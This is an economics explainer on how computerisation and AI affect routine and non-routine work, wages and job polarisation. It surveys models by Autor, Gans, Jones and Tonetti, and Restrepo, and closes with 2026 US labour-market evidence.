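
Q is the economy's total output. L_R is routine work that people do, C is computer capital (routine work that computers do), and L_N is non-routine work, which only people can do. The exponent b, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work contributes to output.

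L_R and C are added because a computer can fully replace a routine worker. No company will pay a person more for routine work than a computer would cost, so routine wages fall as fast as computer prices. The total is multiplied by L_N because production needs both routine and nonroutine work, and more of one makes the other more valuable.

In this model, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more unit of their work. If b is 0.5, output is the square root of the product of routine input and non-routine labour. The table starts with 100 units of each.

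| Routine input (L_R + C) | Non-routine labour (L_N) | Output | Non-routine wage | Routine wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 200 | 283 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When computers quadruple the routine input, the wage for non-routine work doubles. If non-routine labour also doubles, the wage rises by only 41 percent. If non-routine labour quadruples too, the wage does not change.

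These examples hold routine input at 400 while people move into non-routine work. In the full model, companies can buy as many computers as they like at the going price. When more people take up non-routine work, companies buy more computers to go with them, and the wage returns to 1.00. The unlimited supply of computers therefore prevents a lasting fall in non-routine workers' wages when others join them. This assumption fits lawyers better than cleaners, because buying another computer does little to make another cleaner useful.

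The equation leaves out non-routine manual work, which computers neither replaced nor greatly assisted. The data gave little reason to expect such work to be plentiful. The share of Americans in jobs that relied heavily on it fell in every decade from 1960 to 1998, and fell fastest in the 1960s, before computers were common. However, Autor and colleagues measured this work by how much a job required coordinating eyes, hands and feet, which describes driving better than cleaning or care.

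### Why Autor expected cleaners to gain little

Autor used the example of a building site to explain when workers benefit from machines. An excavator replaces many workers who dig with shovels, but it makes the person who can operate it far more productive. Someone who can only use a shovel is worse off. Even the operator's pay may not rise if customers want little extra building, or if many other people can do the same job.

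Doctors, lawyers and engineers were in a strong position because computers gave them information faster, customers bought more of their services as those services improved, and newcomers needed five to ten years of higher education. Cleaners, waiters and home carers were in a weak position. Software could schedule a carer's visits or add up a restaurant bill, but these were minor parts of the job. Customers do not buy much more of these services when the price falls, and most people can do the work with little training.

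Suppose households buy only 5 percent more cleaning when its price falls by 10 percent. If people who lost other jobs increase the number of cleaners by 10 percent, pay has to fall by roughly 20 percent before customers will hire them all.

Rising incomes have the opposite effect, because people spend more on services as they get richer. Computers could therefore help cleaners by making their customers richer. Autor expected this to raise cleaners' pay only when workers were scarce, since higher pay would otherwise attract more people to the job. In an extreme example, research he cites by Hsieh and Moretti found that when house prices rose, so many people became estate agents that their average earnings did not rise.

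### Lousy and lovely jobs

Maarten Goos and Alan Manning introduced the term "job polarisation" in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, a 2003 working paper on Britain. The term means that employment grows in high-paid and low-paid jobs while the share of middle-paid jobs shrinks. In Britain, the lovely jobs were mostly professional and managerial, and the lousy ones were mostly in services.

The United States followed the same pattern. According to Autor, middle-paid jobs in sales, office work, production and labouring fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the middle-paid share also fell in all 16 European countries he examined, by 4.9 percentage points in Portugal and 14.9 in Ireland. The high-paid share rose in all 16, and the low-paid share rose in 14.

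Those European figures are only a rough test of the theory about routine work. The middle-paid group included drivers and building workers, who do a lot of non-routine work, as well as clerks and machine operators.

Pay for manual service work in the United States did not keep rising as the number of jobs grew. In the 1980s and 1990s, manual service workers got larger raises than people in middle-paid jobs. Between 1999 and 2007, employment in manual service jobs grew faster than in any other group of occupations, but pay in those jobs mostly fell after inflation.

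Autor had a "strong hunch" that people who lost middle-paid jobs, or could no longer find them, had started competing for manual work. He cites three studies that found workers making this move. Employers were very short of workers in the 1990s, which would explain why pay rose then but not later. Manual service work thus became both more plentiful and worse paid, although computers still could not do it.

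### Two challenges to the polarisation story

Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt disputed much of this account in 2013. They argued that low-wage service jobs did not begin to grow in the United States until the 2000s, and that changes in the mix of occupations explain little about wage inequality.

Autor replied that other research using modern occupational categories, including official tabulations, showed earlier growth. He accepted that the government had revised its list of occupations too often for fully consistent comparisons over several decades. The critics' point about pay is harder to answer, because low-end employment and wages moved in opposite directions after 1999. Autor himself thought job polarisation would not usually polarise wages.

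Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand found that growth in highly skilled jobs slowed sharply after 2000, which challenged the expectation that such work would be plentiful. They argue that companies need many skilled people while they are adopting a new technology, but fewer once it is running. Graduates then take jobs that need less education, which pushes other workers into even less skilled jobs. Between 1999 and 2012, the share of American graduates in professional, technical and managerial jobs fell by more than a percentage point, while the share in manual service jobs rose by 1.5 points.

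Autor accepted that growth had slowed but suspected that the main cause was the end of the technology bubble in 2000. Investment in computers and software, as a share of the economy, fell by more than a fifth in two years. He also doubted that computers were starting to replace professionals, because if they were, companies would have been buying more computers, not fewer.

That argument no longer offers professionals much reassurance, because the slump in investment that made Autor sceptical has ended. Technology companies are now building data centres as fast as they can find electricians. This doesn't prove that AI is replacing professionals, since the companies may be building for demand that never arrives.

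### When automation removes the expert part of a job

Accounting clerks and stock clerks both used to do a lot of routine paperwork, and computers took over much of it. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared what happened to the two occupations, adjusting pay for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
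| Stock clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Stock clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Basic bookkeeping was the easier part of an accounting clerk's job. Once computers did it, clerks spent more time on problems that required training, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. For stock clerks, computers took over the harder part, the paperwork, and left tasks that almost anyone could do, such as counting, weighing and shelving goods.

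Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They estimated the expertise each task needed from the words in official job descriptions, treating rare words specific to a field as a sign of expertise. Pay tended to fall and employment to rise in occupations that lost expert tasks, and the reverse happened in occupations that lost simple ones.

The key assumption is that the tasks left in a job stay together, so each worker must be able to do all of them. But employers can divide the work differently. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital could ask one person to both advise other doctors and monitor the software, or it could hire a specialist for each. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) adds that an employer may keep a senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to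 include the automated task. Weak hiring of young office workers is consistent with this.

Autor and Thompson also assume that customers buy much more of an occupation's work when it gets cheaper. They acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have been lost because companies needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping.

Language models could reduce the expertise that many skilled manual jobs require, as happened with stock clerks. If AI guidance made beginners reliable plumbers, for example, plumbing would probably pay less. But if AI only handled a plumber's invoices and bookings, the remaining work would be more expert than before.

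Automation can also lead to new kinds of work. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. New work tends to pay more because it needs expertise that few people have. But these jobs took four or five decades to employ less than a fifth of workers, so new work may arrive too slowly for somebody who loses a job this year.

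### The value of the last human task

Some economists expect the tasks that machines can't do to become more valuable because the rest of the work depends on them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to jobs in which doing one task badly spoils the others. The name comes from the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although almost every other part worked.

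Suppose a lawyer has eight hours to divide between reviewing documents and planning a case. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the service is the two qualities multiplied together. Four hours on each gives a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine reviews the documents with a quality of 4, the lawyer can spend all eight hours on planning, and the value doubles to 32. A machine that reviews with a quality of 3, worse than the lawyer's 4, still raises the value to 24.

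The lawyer can therefore become more valuable when a machine takes over half the job. Many forecasts add up the tasks that AI can do, which would miss this gain and exaggerate the loss of work. However, the gain depends on the extra attention being useful. If four hours of planning are enough, the lawyer has a free afternoon but the client's service doesn't improve.

The number of jobs then depends on how much work customers bring. Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. If a lawyer's remaining 10 percent takes the same time per case as before, each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. Clients would have to bring ten times as many cases to keep all the lawyers fully employed. Better service and lower prices may attract more clients, but few markets grow that much.

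Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links" because even unlimited amounts of everything else cannot make up for a shortage of one essential task. Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential.

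An economy of ten workers, each doing one of ten equally important tasks, shows how much this number matters. Suppose machines learn to do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts. The table shows how many times larger the economy's output becomes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Only one worker can do the last task | All ten workers can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

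In this extreme case, machines' output is so plentiful that it costs nothing, and all the income goes to whoever does the last task. If only one of the ten workers is qualified to do it, that person receives all the income. If all ten are qualified, they share a much larger total.

Real machines produce limited amounts, so a large influx of workers can also remove a bottleneck. A shortage of cleaners might limit the economy's output, but if enough people took up cleaning, something else would become the bottleneck and cleaners' pay would fall. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, productivity falls most when too few people do an essential task, while inequality grows when workers concentrate in a narrow set of tasks.

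In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the last weak links disappear and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. They estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic", so the dates deserve little confidence.

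Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the slow growth comes almost entirely from setting the elasticity at 0.2, and that more general AI would not leave people a long list of tasks. Some supposed weak links already look doubtful. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) says people must still decide which hypothesis to test, but models have since made many such decisions while proving theorems. People may keep the job of choosing what the research is for longer, though it needn't employ many of them.

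### If machines can do all the essential work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates every task that growth depends on, and people keep only some of the others.

Wages then approach the value of the computing power that could do the same work. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of somebody's work could earn $12 elsewhere, an employer would pay about $12 for that hour. The limit on a cleaner's wage would also include the cost of the robot. People could still have jobs, but their share of national income would fall towards zero.

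Workers' total income can rise even as their share of all income falls. If their share fell from 60 percent to 6 percent while the economy grew twentyfold, their total income would double. Owners of machines would receive almost all the rest, so people's living standards would depend increasingly on what they owned or what governments redistributed.

Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that machines can do everything valuable. It would not apply to work that customers value because a person does it, such as playing a live concert. But this exception would help few workers unless customers wanted a lot of such work.

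*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the approach to full automation. Workers' income in the model depends on the range of tasks that still need people, multiplied by a measure of how productive the rest of the economy makes those tasks. If the range halves while that measure doubles, income stays the same. If the measure grows more slowly than the range shrinks, income eventually collapses. In this model, wages can therefore rise during much of the process and still end near zero.

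### Is office work shrinking while manual work grows?

American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes these figures from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI. The report estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. Employers have cut these jobs mostly by hiring less rather than by laying people off.

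This differs from the older pattern, in which professional and low-paid service jobs grew while clerical work shrank. However, the rest of the economy has most of the country's jobs, including many non-manual ones in hospitals and schools, so its growth shows only that employers there are still hiring.

The estimate of missing jobs also depends on the trend. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with the 33.4 million expected from the trend. If the underlying growth rate had been about 0.7 percentage points a year lower since 2019, for reasons unrelated to AI, no jobs would be missing. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it began only five months after ChatGPT's release, which is probably too early for AI to have started it. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

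AI's role looks somewhat larger when industries are compared. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. But these industries may have hired unusually many beginners during the pandemic, which would have raised that average.

Measures of AI use by occupation can help to separate the effect of AI on employment from that of interest rates, because the effect of interest rates should not depend on how a company uses AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment fell in occupations where AI was used to automate work, but not in those where it was used to assist workers. This is better evidence of AI's effect than a general decline in office jobs, though companies that were already planning to cut staff may have been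 the most eager to automate. Many other studies measure only what AI could do in an occupation. By that standard, radiology looked threatened for years while hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

People without degrees seem to be doing well. In a September 2026 headline, listed in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, the Wall Street Journal described their job market as among the best in years. But plentiful jobs have not brought large raises in every occupation. Electricians' median pay rose less than the national median in the year to May 2025, despite the demand from data centres.

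The consulting firm McKinsey expects many low-paid jobs to disappear. In *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), it projects that 60 percent of the growth in American employment over the next decade could be in the best-paid two fifths of jobs, especially in healthcare, construction and management. More than 70 percent of the decline could be in the worst-paid two fifths, including office support, retail and transport. At the bottom of the pay scale, this would be the opposite of polarisation.

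About 11 million people (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations, but only one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. These requirements would protect the pay of people who already meet them. They would also push displaced workers towards jobs that anyone can enter, such as cleaning, where the extra competition would hold down wages.

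Governments could reduce that competition by creating other jobs. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, proposes spending some of the revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. He argues that workers can demand better wages when they have several job offers. The experience of the 1990s supports this argument, since manual workers' pay rose when employers were short of staff, even though computers had not made those workers much more productive. But governments would set the pay for many of the new jobs, and a care job created on a tight budget could still be a lousy one.
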